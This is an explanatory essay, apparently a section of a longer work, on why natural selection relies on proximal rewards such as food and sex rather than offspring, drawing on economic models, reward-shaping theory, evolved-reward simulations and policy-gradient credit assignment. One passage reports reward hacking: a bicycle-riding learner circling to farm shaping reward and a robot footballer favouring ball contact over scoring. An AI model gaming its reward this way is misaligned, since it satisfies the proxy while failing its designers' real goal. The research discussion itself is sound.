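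So a y of zero is best if the options really are equally good, on average, whenever the animal thinks they are. An animal that draws the right conclusion from every impression meets this condition. It will still make mistakes when its information is poor, but a liking for food would only add to them. An animal with flawed beliefs could meet the condition only if its errors happened to balance exactly at the point of indifference. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that an individual who fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world would do strictly better wanting only descendants than also wanting food or sex.

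How much an animal likes something is therefore a poor guide to how much that thing contributes to fitness. The strength of the liking depends on how the animal misjudges borderline cases. In the example, an animal whose perceived gain from eating averages 0.2 has a true average gain of only 0.12. It usually overrates eating, yet it is still better off with a liking that pushes it to eat more. The liking should also be stronger when the animal's beliefs are less informative. If the average true gain were 0.02 + 0.1δ, the best y would be 0.2 instead of 0.04. Samuelson and Swinkels use this result to explain why people can't go more than a few seconds without blinking, since nobody is likely to have a reliable reason not to blink. Conversely, an animal that enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship.

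A liking makes up for only some of what the animal doesn't know. In another of their examples, the animal knows exactly how likely it is to succeed if it accepts, and this chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Its chance if it rejects is always one-third, but its impression of that chance is pure noise. With no liking (y = 0), it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The best value of y, one-third, raises this to about 52.5 per cent. If the animal knew that its chance after rejecting was one-third, it would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time.

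Likings can also vary with the situation. Samuelson and Swinkels suppose that hunters could judge fairly well whether a hunt was too dangerous, because they could see where the animals were moving, but had little idea how likely a famine was. Hunters who always liked meat strongly would go on hunts that were too dangerous, while those who liked it weakly might pass up meat when a famine could be coming. A moderate liking for meat, combined with discomfort at leaving meat uneaten when it is within reach, avoids both problems. This would explain why people who can leave cashews in the pantry find them hard to resist on the coffee table.

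Even if knowledge is better than liking, animals may inherit likings because selection can adjust a taste much more easily, Samuelson and Swinkels argue. If some people like carrots a little more than others, selection will favour whichever strength of liking works best, however complicated the effect of carrots on the body. An inborn understanding of vitamin A would require many more changes to the brain. Samuelson and Swinkels contrast nutrition with grammar, of which people do seem to inherit some knowledge. A basic grammar fits in a couple of dozen pages, whereas even a summary of what is known about nutrition would take thousands.

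They also say that nobody could learn how particular nutrients affect births by trial and error quickly enough to be useful. This amounts to step 5 for diet, which they assume rather than derive. The model requires only that animals have mistaken beliefs when they decide, even if they could eventually correct those beliefs.

### Offspring as one goal among several

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask how selection could best combine what ancestors' experience has established with what an individual finds out for itself. As a metaphor for the long-run result of selection, they treat nature as a designer who chooses the individual's utility function. Their y, unlike Samuelson and Swinkels's, is the number of offspring, adjusted for quality. The individual's action, such as how much fat to eat, is x. Lasting facts about the environment, such as the energy value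 of fatty food, are s, and local facts, such as where the prey is today, are t.

The individual always knows t. Whether it also needs a utility for things other than offspring depends on whether it is born knowing s and on how closely its utility can vary with t.

| | Utility varies with every local fact | Utility doesn't vary with local facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual knows the lasting facts | Wanting only offspring is enough | Wanting only offspring is enough |
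| Individual doesn't know them | A desire for exactly the right action in each situation is enough | Wanting only offspring is generally not enough |

Rayo and Robson regard the bottom right-hand cell as the most realistic for humans. People aren't born knowing, for example, that their children benefit when the parents' immune systems are compatible, though there is evidence that compatible partners smell better to them. An individual in the bottom left-hand cell would act like an automaton with a separate instruction for every situation. They suspect that such an individual would be less efficient than an intelligent animal that draws its own conclusions, though they call the argument speculative.

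For the remaining case they prove, under some assumptions about how actions affect offspring, that the following utility function leads to the best possible action:

U = y + α(x, s).

The individual wants offspring, and also has a direct preference, α, among actions. The preference reflects the lasting facts that the individual doesn't know.

Suppose that an individual's offspring fall off with the square of the distance between the amount of some food it eats and the best amount. Inherited information points to 10 units a day and the individual's own information to 14. If the inherited information is three times as precise, the best estimate is ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 14 = 11 units. An individual that wanted only offspring, and had only its own information, would eat 14. Adding a dislike of −3(x − 10)², where x is the amount eaten, fixes this, because the individual then gives closeness to 10 three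 times as much weight as closeness to 14, and eats 11. If the individual's own information were three times as precise instead, the dislike should be a ninth as strong, and the individual would eat 13.

Rayo and Robson apply the idea to a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because there are so many to cross. An inherited fear of large animals with fangs can be strong because hikers rarely have a good reason to approach one. They often have good reasons to cross a river, so it is better to leave more of that decision to them.

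Rayo and Robson note that the number of offspring depends on the action and the circumstances, so one could write the same preferences without mentioning offspring. The y in the formula therefore doesn't show that people have a separate desire for children. With either formula, the individual would give up some expected offspring for more food.

The formula also makes the demanding assumption that the individual can predict how each action will affect its offspring. This requires foresight rather than learning from results. A mouse presumably does not know that mating leads to birth, so wanting offspring would not help it decide when to mate. People do know this, but they have usually judged poorly how diet or the choice of a mate affects a child's health.

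In a later version of the paper, Rayo and Robson (2013) argue that the strength of a preference depends on how ignorant the individual is of the outcome's importance, and is not proportional to how much the outcome adds to fitness. This is close to Samuelson and Swinkels's conclusion. Rayo and Robson also use the model to help explain the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that has accompanied rising incomes in many countries. A desire for food or comfort that once compensated for ignorance can lead people away from having children when conditions change.

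### Reproductive value

Selection could also supply an estimate of how well things are going. Biologists already have a measure of this kind. Reproductive value, which R. A. Fisher introduced in 1930, is the expected future contribution of an individual of a given age to later generations. In a population of constant size, counting only females, it follows the rule

v(a) = m(a) + S(a)v(a + 1),

where m(a) is the average number of daughters born to a female at age a and S(a) is her chance of surviving to the next age. A value function in reinforcement learning has the same form, with reward in place of daughters and a discount factor in place of survival.

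Suppose that 65 per cent of newborn girls reach the age of five and 57 per cent reach 15. In a population of constant size, a newborn girl will have one daughter on average, so her reproductive value is 1. The value of a girl of five is 1/0.65, or 1.54, because she has already survived the most dangerous years. At 15 it is 1/0.57, or 1.75. If a mother had an inborn sense of these values, she could revise her expected number of granddaughters when her daughter turned five, at least ten years before the first one was born.

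Robson makes a similar comparison with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue could look only a limited number of moves ahead, so it had to score the positions it reached, based on the remaining pieces and a summary of their arrangement. The weights in these scores might come from a statistical analysis of many complete games. In the same way, selection acting on the results of many complete lives can shape an animal's sense of which situations are good.

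### When an added reward changes the goal

Does a learner that gets rewards along the way still pursue the final result? Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of added reward that never changes which course of action is best. Give every state a number, Φ, called its potential. Whenever the learner moves from state s to state s′, add the reward

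F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The learner gains when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses when it moves back.

The theorem is easy to check with no discounting (γ = 1), using the reproductive values above as potentials. Suppose a mother's only primary reward is 1 for each granddaughter. Her potential is 0 before she has a daughter, 1 at the daughter's birth, 1.54 when the daughter is 5, 1.75 when the daughter is 15, and 0 once the daughter has died or finished having children.

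| What happens to the daughter | Added rewards, in order | Reward for granddaughters | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dies before she is five | +1, −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dies between five and 15 | +1, +0.54, −1.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches 15 but has no daughters | +1, +0.54, +0.21, −1.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches 15 and has two daughters | +1, +0.54, +0.21, −1.75 | 2 | 2 |

The added rewards cancel out in every row, because the mother later gives back each potential she gains. The total is always the number of granddaughters, so the added rewards cannot make a worse course of action look better in the long run. But they arrive decades earlier, so she can learn sooner. With discounting, or with a starting potential other than zero, the added rewards sum to the same fixed amount whatever she does, so they still don't change which course of action looks better.

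Other added rewards do not have this guarantee. In one well-known case, a program learning to ride a bicycle to a goal got extra reward for moving closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward on each loop. With potentials, a loop back to the same place would have earned no extra reward overall. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot footballer that gets extra reward for reaching the ball. If that reward is large enough, the robot earns more by touching the ball than by scoring.

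Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner given added rewards based on potentials updates its estimates in the same way as one that gets no added rewards but starts with estimates based on those potentials. For many ways of choosing actions, the two behave identically. An animal's behaviour might therefore not show whether it has a reward of this kind or was born expecting certain states to be good.

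Dayan (2022) suggests in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* that a pleasant taste is an early estimate of a food's nutritional value, which the gut later confirms or cancels. He simulated a learner that found food on 30 per cent of trials and got the nutritional benefit ten steps after tasting it. Temporal-difference learning was slow with only the delayed benefit, and much faster when a taste signal of the right size lasted until digestion. When the taste signal faded too early, the learner's estimate rose quickly, dipped and then recovered to the right value.

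In Dayan's scheme, a very sweet food with no nutritional value brings a reward when the animal tastes it and an equal loss when the gut detects no nutrients. An animal should therefore lose interest in the food after enough experience. Researchers have tested this by letting animals lick one substance while a tube delivers a different one to the stomach. Dayan concludes from these experiments that how much animals eat in the long run depends mainly on the gut's response.

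But the gut's response is also an inherited reward. It can cancel a misleading taste, but no later signal cancels the pleasure of a lifetime of good meals if they lead to no grandchildren. Sex is a clearer case, because couples who use contraception still enjoy it, and no corresponding loss follows when there is no baby. Relative to fitness, these rewards are more like the bicycle's reward for moving closer than like differences in potential, because they replace the final goal instead of giving its reward earlier.

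Potential-based rewards alone would not be enough for an animal that gets no reward from its descendants. If the mother in the table had no reward for granddaughters, every row would total zero, and in the long run she would have no reason to prefer one course of action to another. The theorem protects a final reward that the learner already receives, and step 5 suggests that most animals have no usable reward for grandchildren. So where selection relies on rewards, at least some of them must be worth pursuing for themselves. Under Singh and colleagues' definition, selection can favour such rewards even though they change what the individual is trying to achieve.

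### Alternatives to proximal reward

Selection can fix a response directly instead of giving an animal rewards to learn from, as when a frightened animal freezes. Samuelson and Swinkels cite the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who observes that such responses have the advantage, unlike reasoned ones, of having been tested over evolutionary time. But fixed responses become unwieldy when an animal has to choose among many options. Robson points out that choosing correctly between any two foods from a list of N would take N(N − 1)/2 separate instructions. For 100 foods, that is 4,950 instructions, whereas 100 utilities and the ability to compare them would be enough.

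Selection can also supply inborn expectations, and Wiewiora proved that these can have the same effect on learning as added rewards. A detailed understanding of causes is harder to inherit, for the reason Samuelson and Swinkels give in discussing carrots and vitamin A. Selection might also adjust how an animal treats risk. *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* describes a model in which animals rely on nearer goals because fitness is determined over more than a lifespan. In the model's unpredictable environments, nearer goals alone do not maximize fitness, but animals can reach the maximum if they also give extra weight to bad outcomes.

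Planning avoids the long wait for reproductive outcomes, because a planner acts on what it expects to happen. A woman can choose a reliable husband because she expects him to feed her children, without first seeing the results of choosing an unreliable one. To do this she needs fairly accurate beliefs about husbands and children, and a goal to plan for. The goal could be immediate, like a full stomach, or distant, like grandchildren. The claim in step 5 is only that she can't learn much from how many grandchildren she has, so selection could still make her want them. But that desire would be of little use to an animal that couldn't foresee having grandchildren.

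## Simulations in which the reward itself evolves

The economists' models work out which desires selection would favour. Computer scientists have simulated that selection by giving learners many different rewards and keeping the rewards whose learners did best. These experiments bear on step 6, the claim that selection must install proximal rewards. A few researchers have instead rewarded simulated animals for fitness itself.

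### The optimal reward

Singh and colleagues describe nested searches in which the outer search selects the optimal reward, the one for which the agents that learn from it have the highest average fitness.

The candidate rewards always include a fitness-based reward, which adds up over a lifetime to exactly the agent's fitness. If fitness were the number of children, this reward would be 1 at each birth and 0 at all other times. The optimal reward can never do worse than the fitness-based one, because the search could have picked that one. This is true by definition, so experiments can only show how large the gap between the two is and what the optimal reward looks like.

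How much other rewards can outperform a fitness-based reward depends on the learner. An agent with unlimited time, an unchanging world and a learning method certain to find the best behaviour could maximise its fitness with a fitness-based reward. Other rewards have an advantage only when the agent has some limitation, such as a short life or a poor memory.

### Opening boxes

Singh and colleagues first tested the idea with a simulated animal that lives alone on a grid of 6 by 6 squares, which barriers divide into four connected rooms. Two of the four corners contain boxes, and the pair of corners varies from life to life, giving six possible worlds. At each step the animal can move one square, open a box or eat. A closed box contains food, but the food escapes unless the animal eats it on the step right after opening the box. An open box has a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step.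 After a meal the animal is full for one step and then hungry again. Its fitness is the number of meals it eats.

The agent uses Q-learning. It keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, which estimates the discounted reward that will follow. It usually takes the action with the highest number, but occasionally acts at random. When an action leads from state s to state s′ and brings reward r, the agent replaces Q(s, a) with

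(1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b)],

where max Q(s′, b) is the highest number for any action b in the new state. This is temporal-difference learning again, with a separate value for each action. Suppose that α is 0.1, γ is 0.99, every number starts at zero, and eating brings a reward of 0.7. After the first meal, the number for eating rises to 0.07, but the number for opening the box is still zero. It rises only the next time the agent opens a box, to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.07, or about 0.007. If opening a box brought a reward of 0.1 in itself, its number would rise to 0.01 on the first try, even if the agent then failed to eat.

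The researchers let the reward depend only on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of the two boxes. They tried 54,000 combinations of values and averaged the fitness for each over 200 lives. In the "constant" condition, a life lasted 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the "step" condition, a life lasted 20,000 steps, with no food for the first half. The table compares the best reward in each condition with the best fitness-based reward, which can distinguish only between having just eaten and being hungry.

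| State of the agent and boxes | Constant: best | Constant: fitness-based | Step: best | Step: fitness-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box just opened, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box just opened, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
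| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward led to more meals than the best fitness-based reward in both conditions. In the constant condition, the best reward includes a positive reward for opening a box, which does not add to fitness unless a meal follows. In the step condition, opening a box brings −0.01 and any other hungry state brings −0.05. During the foodless half of life, the agent can learn only from that difference, but it is enough to teach the agent where the boxes are and how to reach them. With the fitness-based reward, every step in that half brings −0.01, whatever the agent does.

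The best reward also led agents to run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both. Most agents with the best fitness-based reward waited beside one box for it to close, which takes ten steps on average, longer than the walk to the other box. Some other rewards led agents to open boxes even more often, but those agents spent less time eating and got fewer meals.

Even the fitness-based rewards in the table include a small penalty for hunger, and they would have done much worse without it. The numbers in the agent's own table start near zero. The penalty pushes the numbers for actions the agent has tried below zero, so untried actions have higher numbers and the agent explores.

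The best reward reflects the fact that in all six worlds an agent has to open a box before it can eat. The locations of the boxes differ between worlds, so the agent has to learn them.

Singh and colleagues note that they could just as well have measured fitness by births instead of meals. The definition of the optimal reward would be the same, but an agent can eat hundreds of times in one simulated lifetime, whereas most people have only a few children. The experiment therefore shows that the optimal reward can differ from fitness, but it does not test what happens when reproductive outcomes are rare. The step condition comes closest to testing this, because agents get no outcomes for half of their lives.

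The search was also more thorough than natural selection, because the researchers tested every candidate, while selection can act only on variants that happen to arise. Testing 54,000 rewards for 200 lives each took 10.8 million lives for each condition and each setting of the learning method. That is not far below the 13 to 20 million people who live and die while a variant with a 1 per cent advantage spreads.

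### Thirst and curiosity

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) gives an earlier, simpler example of a proximal reward. Food was in one corner of a similar grid and water in another. Only eating added to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Of the 3,240 rewards tested, every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised being hungry and thirsty more than being only hungry. The best extra penalty was 0.04. With a much larger one, the agent avoided thirst at the expense of eating.

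The second experiment in the 2010 paper used a different kind of learner. A bird lives on a grid of 3 by 3 squares, in which each row is a dead-end corridor. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only when it is on the same square. It learns a model of what usually follows each action in each place and uses it to plan, but the model does not record where the bird has just looked. The model therefore predicts that worms may reappear wherever the bird has found them before.

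The researchers considered rewards of the form

r = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The second part is 0 if the bird repeats itself immediately and 0.9 if ten steps have passed, so it acts as a reward for novelty. Each bird lived for 10,000 steps.

| Reward | Weight on eating (β₁) | Weight on novelty (β₂) | Average worms eaten |
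| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (moves at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The birds with the fitness-based reward usually got stuck because their models predicted food where there was none. They did worse than birds that moved at random, which kept moving. Birds with the best reward explored systematically throughout life and got a worm about every 24 steps.

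This gap of more than 370 times is due to the bird's faulty model, so it is not evidence about delayed or rare rewards. A bird that remembered which corridors it had just visited would presumably have needed a reward for novelty much less. As in the model of Samuelson and Swinkels, where a liking for food corrects mistaken beliefs, the reward makes up for something the individual gets wrong. The researchers also chose novelty as a candidate because they expected it to help, so the search found only how much weight to give it.

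### Selection through birth and death

In these experiments a researcher scored each life, whereas in nature animals with better rewards simply leave more young. David Ackley and Michael Littman had combined evolution and learning in 1991. In their method, as described in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020), each agent inherited the starting weights of two neural networks. One chose actions and changed with experience. The other stayed fixed for life and evaluated the agent's situation, and these evaluations guided the changes in the first. Singh, Lewis and Barto point out that this method evolves secondary rewards directly, so what the agent inherits is closer to a value function than to a primary reward.

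In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) let the whole reward evolve in a population of 130 to 150 agents. They note that earlier experiments, including those of Singh's group and of Zheng and colleagues (2020), had evolved rewards for single agents. Their agents are discs that push themselves around a walled area and eat by touching food. Eating gives an agent energy, and moving or staying alive uses it up. Agents with more energy are more likely to have a child and less likely to die, and the risk of death also rises with age. A child has one parent, which gives it 40 per cent of its energy.

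The child also inherits the two weights in the parent's reward, with small random changes:

reward = w₁ × food eaten + 0.01 × w₂ × strength of movement.

Each newborn agent starts with a random network instead of inheriting what its parent learned, and it learns only from its own life.

All the weights started near zero. After 300 to 400 generations, the weight on food was positive in nearly all agents in five separate runs, and mostly above 4 on a scale from −10 to 10. This happened because agents that found food rewarding learned to eat, and so had more children.

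The weight on movement was slightly negative in three runs, as one would expect if movement wastes energy, and strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for moving helps newborns, which may otherwise have nothing to learn from until they happen to touch food. They add that it could harm adults that already know how to forage, so rewards might need to change with age. When the food supply moved from corner to corner, the weight on movement was mostly negative in all five runs.

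Selection on rewards was weaker when food was easy to get. In a smaller area with the same food supply, agents ate about four and a half times as much per step, and the reward weight on food rarely became large. In environments that also had poor or poisonous food, the weights on those foods were unstable. This fits the earlier point that selection produces a strong reward only for a dependable and important sign of success.

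Fitness here means real descendants, which makes this simulation a better model of nature than one that counts meals. It cannot show that a reward for births would have done worse than a reward for food, because no agent could inherit a reward for births. It does show how much more an agent can learn from food. Agents ate about once every 1,000 steps and each generation took roughly 25,000 to 34,000 steps, so an agent ate about 25 to 34 times per generation, while an agent in a population of steady size has one child on average.

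The researchers also had to choose a world in which the population would survive. Doubling the energy needed for movement wiped out all ten test populations.

### Mothers who revise the reward

Bailey (2024), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated creatures that inherit a reward function their mothers have adjusted. It has separate weights for eating, having offspring, and collecting coins, among other things. A mother compares the reward she has received from each source with the amount she inherited as normal for her age. If she has received more than expected from coins, for example, she passes on a slightly higher weight for coins, and if less, a slightly lower one.

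Coins were useless, but Bailey started the creatures with a weight of 0.3 for collecting one, compared with 1 for producing an offspring. He then increased the supply of coins from 10 every ten seconds to more than 100. Creatures whose behaviour was fixed spent so much time on coins that their population died out once the supply passed about 40. Creatures that could learn but had fixed rewards lasted about 50 per cent longer before dying out too. Populations in which mothers adjusted the rewards survived even when the supply passed 250. The weight for coins fell because mothers who collected many coins left fewer young, so fewer creatures inherited a strong interest in them.

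The adjustment could also strengthen a useful reward. When coins supplied energy and made reproduction more likely, their weight in the reward rose to the maximum, which took about 8,000 seconds for a weak benefit and 4,000 for a strong one. A creature lives for at most about 200 seconds, so these changes took at least about 40 and 20 lifetimes, respectively. When the coins were poisonous, their weight fell almost to zero.

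The creatures with fixed rewards were already rewarded for offspring and penalized for dying early, but their population collapsed before they learned to ignore coins. Bailey thinks they could have earned more reward by collecting fewer coins, eating more and breeding more. Their failure to discover this supports step 5, but the evidence is weak. Four coins brought more reward than one offspring, so the creatures may have been learning quite well to pursue coins rather than offspring.

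Bailey considers the alternative of a single large reward for each surviving offspring and rejects it because the signal would be sparse. An animal would have to perform many unrewarded actions by chance before it had any surviving young, so it would learn slowly. The reward for offspring in his simulation avoids most of this problem because young are born the instant two suitable creatures touch, and the reward arrives as soon as one for mating would.

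The simulation also gives its creatures several advantages over real animals. They all share one learned network, so a newborn starts with what the whole population has learned. Bailey trained this network beforehand, and whenever a population died out during training he started a new one. Genes do not pass on the kind of adjustments these mothers make, although a parent might do something similar by teaching.

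The results changed again when bodies could evolve as well. If the supply of coins grew slowly, selection produced smaller, shorter-lived creatures that could withstand the distraction, and a very large population collected nearly every coin without collapsing. If the supply grew quickly, selection acted too slowly and the population died out, even though the rewards could also evolve.

### Rewarding fitness itself

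Abrantes and colleagues removed the outer search. Their simulated animals have a reward that follows directly from the survival of their genes, so the researchers did not need to find a proximal substitute.

The animals live on a grid of 50 by 50 squares, where they gather food, attack each other and reproduce. They can have young between the ages of 5 and 40 steps and die by 50. At each step, an agent i that is still alive receives

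reward = sum of k(i, j) over every living agent j,

where k(i, j) is the share of genes that i and j have in common. The sum includes the agent itself. In the simpler of two worlds, offspring are exact copies of a single parent, so k is 1 within a family and 0 outside it. An agent with two living offspring and no other relatives receives 3 at each step, and 2 if one of them starves. In the other world, agents have 32 genes and two parents, and a child of unrelated parents adds 0.5 to the reward of each. The program works out the relatedness and includes it in the reward, whereas a woman deciding how much to help her brother can't observe it.

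A dying agent also receives a final reward for the relatives that will carry its genes afterwards, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. If two full copies of its genes survived indefinitely and γ were 0.9, this reward would be 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20. The researchers calculate that running the simulation forward to find the final reward could take 88 steps for a world of up to 100 agents, which is longer than a whole life. They instead use the estimates of future reward that the agent's living relatives have already learned, so the agent is in effect rewarded at death for descendants that do not exist yet.

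This reward arrives at every step but changes only when a relative is born or dies. That happens often in a large family. If a family keeps 50 members and none lives longer than 50 steps, at least one dies per step on average. But frequent changes also make it harder to tell how much one agent's actions contributed, because others' actions cause most of the births and deaths.

The learning method overcomes this by using a great deal of experience. In the simpler world, the researchers train five networks, each of which can control a whole family, and run 400 copies of the world at once. Each update uses one step from every living agent in every copy. Even if only five agents were alive in each copy at each step, a run of 500 steps would cover at least 20,000 lives. By the earlier calculation, about 820 lives under each option are enough to detect a 10 per cent difference in the number of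 surviving children. The agents also sometimes act at random, which helps to separate the effects of their actions from other influences, as a coin toss would if the mother used it to decide whether to take her baby foraging.

With this reward, the networks learned first to survive, then to reproduce, and then to recognise relatives and stop attacking them. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on some of their food. An agent rewarded only for its own survival would not have learned to let itself be eaten. When the researchers prevented attacks within one family at that stage, the family shrank.

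Abrantes and colleagues compared their method with a standard evolutionary one, which tries random variations of a network and favours those that do well. Their agents formed larger populations, lived longer and had more young. When the two kinds of family shared a world, the families from the evolutionary method soon died out. The comparison is somewhat biased towards their method, because the evolutionary method was not designed for worlds in which many agents learn at once. It also does not test a reward for offspring against an evolved proximal reward.

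The success of this method is compatible with step 5, because no agent has to learn from the results of a single life. Each agent is born with a network that has already learned from thousands of other lives. The agents can also see how closely related their neighbours are, how large their own family is and how many agents there are in the world. The researchers describe such a reward as "given by God" and accept that it can exist only in a simulation.

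To speed up training, they also used a more immediate reward, the amount of food that relatives collect at each step, weighted by relatedness. They explain that a family that gathers food badly takes some time to lose members to starvation, so the reward based on living relatives lags behind the behaviour that causes it. When they trained their larger networks without the food reward, the same four stages appeared, but learning took longer and some families fell behind others for a while.

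The food reward is a good substitute partly because food reliably turns into offspring in this world. An agent of fertile age that has stored enough food reproduces automatically as soon as there is an empty square beside it, so it can't eat well and choose to have no young.

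## How machines learn from a single final outcome

The networks that Abrantes and colleagues trained learned from thousands of simulated lives, and other programs have learned from even less feedback per attempt. Some play chess better than any person after learning only from wins, draws and losses, and language models improve at mathematics when rewarded only for a correct final answer. No single attempt shows which of a program's actions deserved the credit, but these programs make so many attempts that the mistakes in assigning credit mostly cancel. Their success is therefore consistent with step 5 of the argument, that a lifetime learner cannot assign credit from reproductive outcomes.

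### The policy-gradient rule

A policy is the learner's way of choosing actions, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The simplest way to train a policy from a final result is the policy-gradient rule, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

1. The agent plays a complete episode, choosing each action at random with the probabilities that its policy gives.
2. The program takes the final score, R, and subtracts a baseline, b, which is usually the average score of other recent episodes.
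3. If the difference is positive, the program makes every action in that episode more likely. If it is negative, the program makes every action less likely.

In symbols, if the episode had T actions and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, or parameters, the update is

θ ← θ + α(R − b)[∇log p(a₁) + ∇log p(a₂) + … + ∇log p(a_T)].

Here p(a₁) is the probability the policy gave to the first action, ∇log p(a₁) is the change in the parameters that would raise this probability fastest, and α sets the step size. The same number, R − b, multiplies every term, so a blunder in a game the agent won gets as much credit as the winning move.

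Trainers of language models use the same rule, treating each token (a word or part of a word) as an action. RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that they estimate the average score from a sample because they cannot compute it over all possible answers. The simplest version in RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* gives each answer one reward and uses the average reward in the batch as the baseline.

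Suppose an agent makes ten choices per episode, each between a good and a bad option, and begins by choosing at random. It receives only a total score, the number of good choices, which averages 5 at first. If it scores 7, the rule makes all ten choices more likely, including the three bad ones. If it scores 4 in the next episode, the rule makes that episode's choices less likely, including the four good ones.

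Over many episodes these errors cancel. The other nine choices add 4.5 points on average, so the total averages 5.5 when the agent gets the fourth choice right and 4.5 when it gets it wrong, compared with a baseline of 5. The right option therefore gains on average and the wrong one loses, and the same is true of the other nine choices.

Because the agent chooses its actions at random, it also avoids confounding, for the same reason as an experimenter who tosses a coin.

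### Why longer episodes are noisier

In the example, the fourth choice changes the total by one point, while the other nine together typically move it up or down by 1.5 points. If the episode had 100 choices, the fourth would still change the total by one point, but the others would typically move it by about 5. The table shows how many episodes the program would need to detect the effect of one choice, using the same standard as the earlier calculations about births, an effect of 2.8 standard errors.

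| Choices per episode | Effect of one choice | Typical variation from the others | Episodes needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 1.5 | 71 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 | 780 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 15.8 | 7,800 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 50.0 | 78,000 |

The number of episodes grows in proportion to their length. Since each episode is also longer, the total number of actions grows with the square of the length, from about 710 in the top row to 780 million in the bottom row.

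An agent with 10,000 choices to learn can learn them all from the same episodes, so it doesn't need a separate 78,000 for each. It also doesn't have to be confident about a choice before adjusting it, because it makes many small adjustments and the wrong ones tend to cancel. The baseline further reduces the number of episodes needed, from about 850 to 71 in the ten-choice example.

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) shows that, in general, the variance of the policy-gradient estimate grows nearly linearly with the number of steps. Programmers often reduce this variance by discounting later rewards or by using a value function. According to the paper, discounting biases the estimate if actions have long-lasting effects, and a value function may bias it too.

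### AlphaZero and OpenAI Five

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It received a reward only at the end of each game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero had played 44 million games of chess and 24 million of shogi in training.

AlphaZero used the final results of its games to train a value function, which estimated who was likely to win from any position. Before each move it searched ahead through hundreds of positions, scored them with this function, and then trained its policy to prefer the moves that the search rated best. The final result therefore led to a separate training signal for each move, instead of simply reinforcing every move of a won game. This was possible because the program had the exact rules of chess and could work out the consequences of moves it never played. Because it played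 against itself, the two sides were always about equally strong, so the result was rarely certain in advance.

OpenAI Five was a team of five agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. A game of Dota lasts about 45 minutes, and each agent took about 20,000 actions per game, compared with about 40 moves per player in chess. OpenAI trained the agents with a policy-gradient method, without any search, and added rewards for events during the game, such as earning gold and killing opponents, and penalties for dying. Rewards like these can change which behavior is optimal unless they follow the potential rule of Ng, Harada and Russell. Even with the added rewards, OpenAI Five needed about 45,000 years of play, or roughly 500 million games.

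These totals cannot show how much the added rewards helped, because the games and methods were so different. In a smaller but more informative experiment in 2018, OpenAI trained an agent to play one-against-one Dota with a reward only for winning or losing. It learned about ten times more slowly than agents with the added rewards and stalled for a while, but still reached the level of a good amateur or semi-professional.

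### How experience grows with the horizon

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measured the effect of the horizon on its own. At each step, their agent saw a handwritten digit and got a reward of 1 for naming it correctly. The digits came in random order, so no answer affected anything later. The researchers then made credit assignment artificially harder by sharing the credit for each reward with earlier answers, using a discount factor of

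γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1),

where h is a horizon that they varied from 1 to 256 steps. When h is 1, only the answer that earned the reward gets credit.

In theory, the noise in each update has a fixed part and a part proportional to h + 1/h − 2, where h is the horizon. This expression is 0 when h is 1 and about 254 when h is 256, so the experience needed to reach a given accuracy should rise roughly linearly with the horizon. The number of steps that agents needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy followed this prediction closely, though less well for short horizons and large networks.

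Doubling an already long horizon therefore roughly doubles the experience needed. This is a favourable case because the agent gets a reward at every step, so it never has to find a long sequence of right actions by chance before seeing any success. Hilton and colleagues left out sparse rewards and exploration, and they warn that sparse or noisy rewards could change the relation. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) instead examined how predictable training is, and found that small runs in two game-like environments accurately predict the performance of runs with up to a hundred times as much computation.

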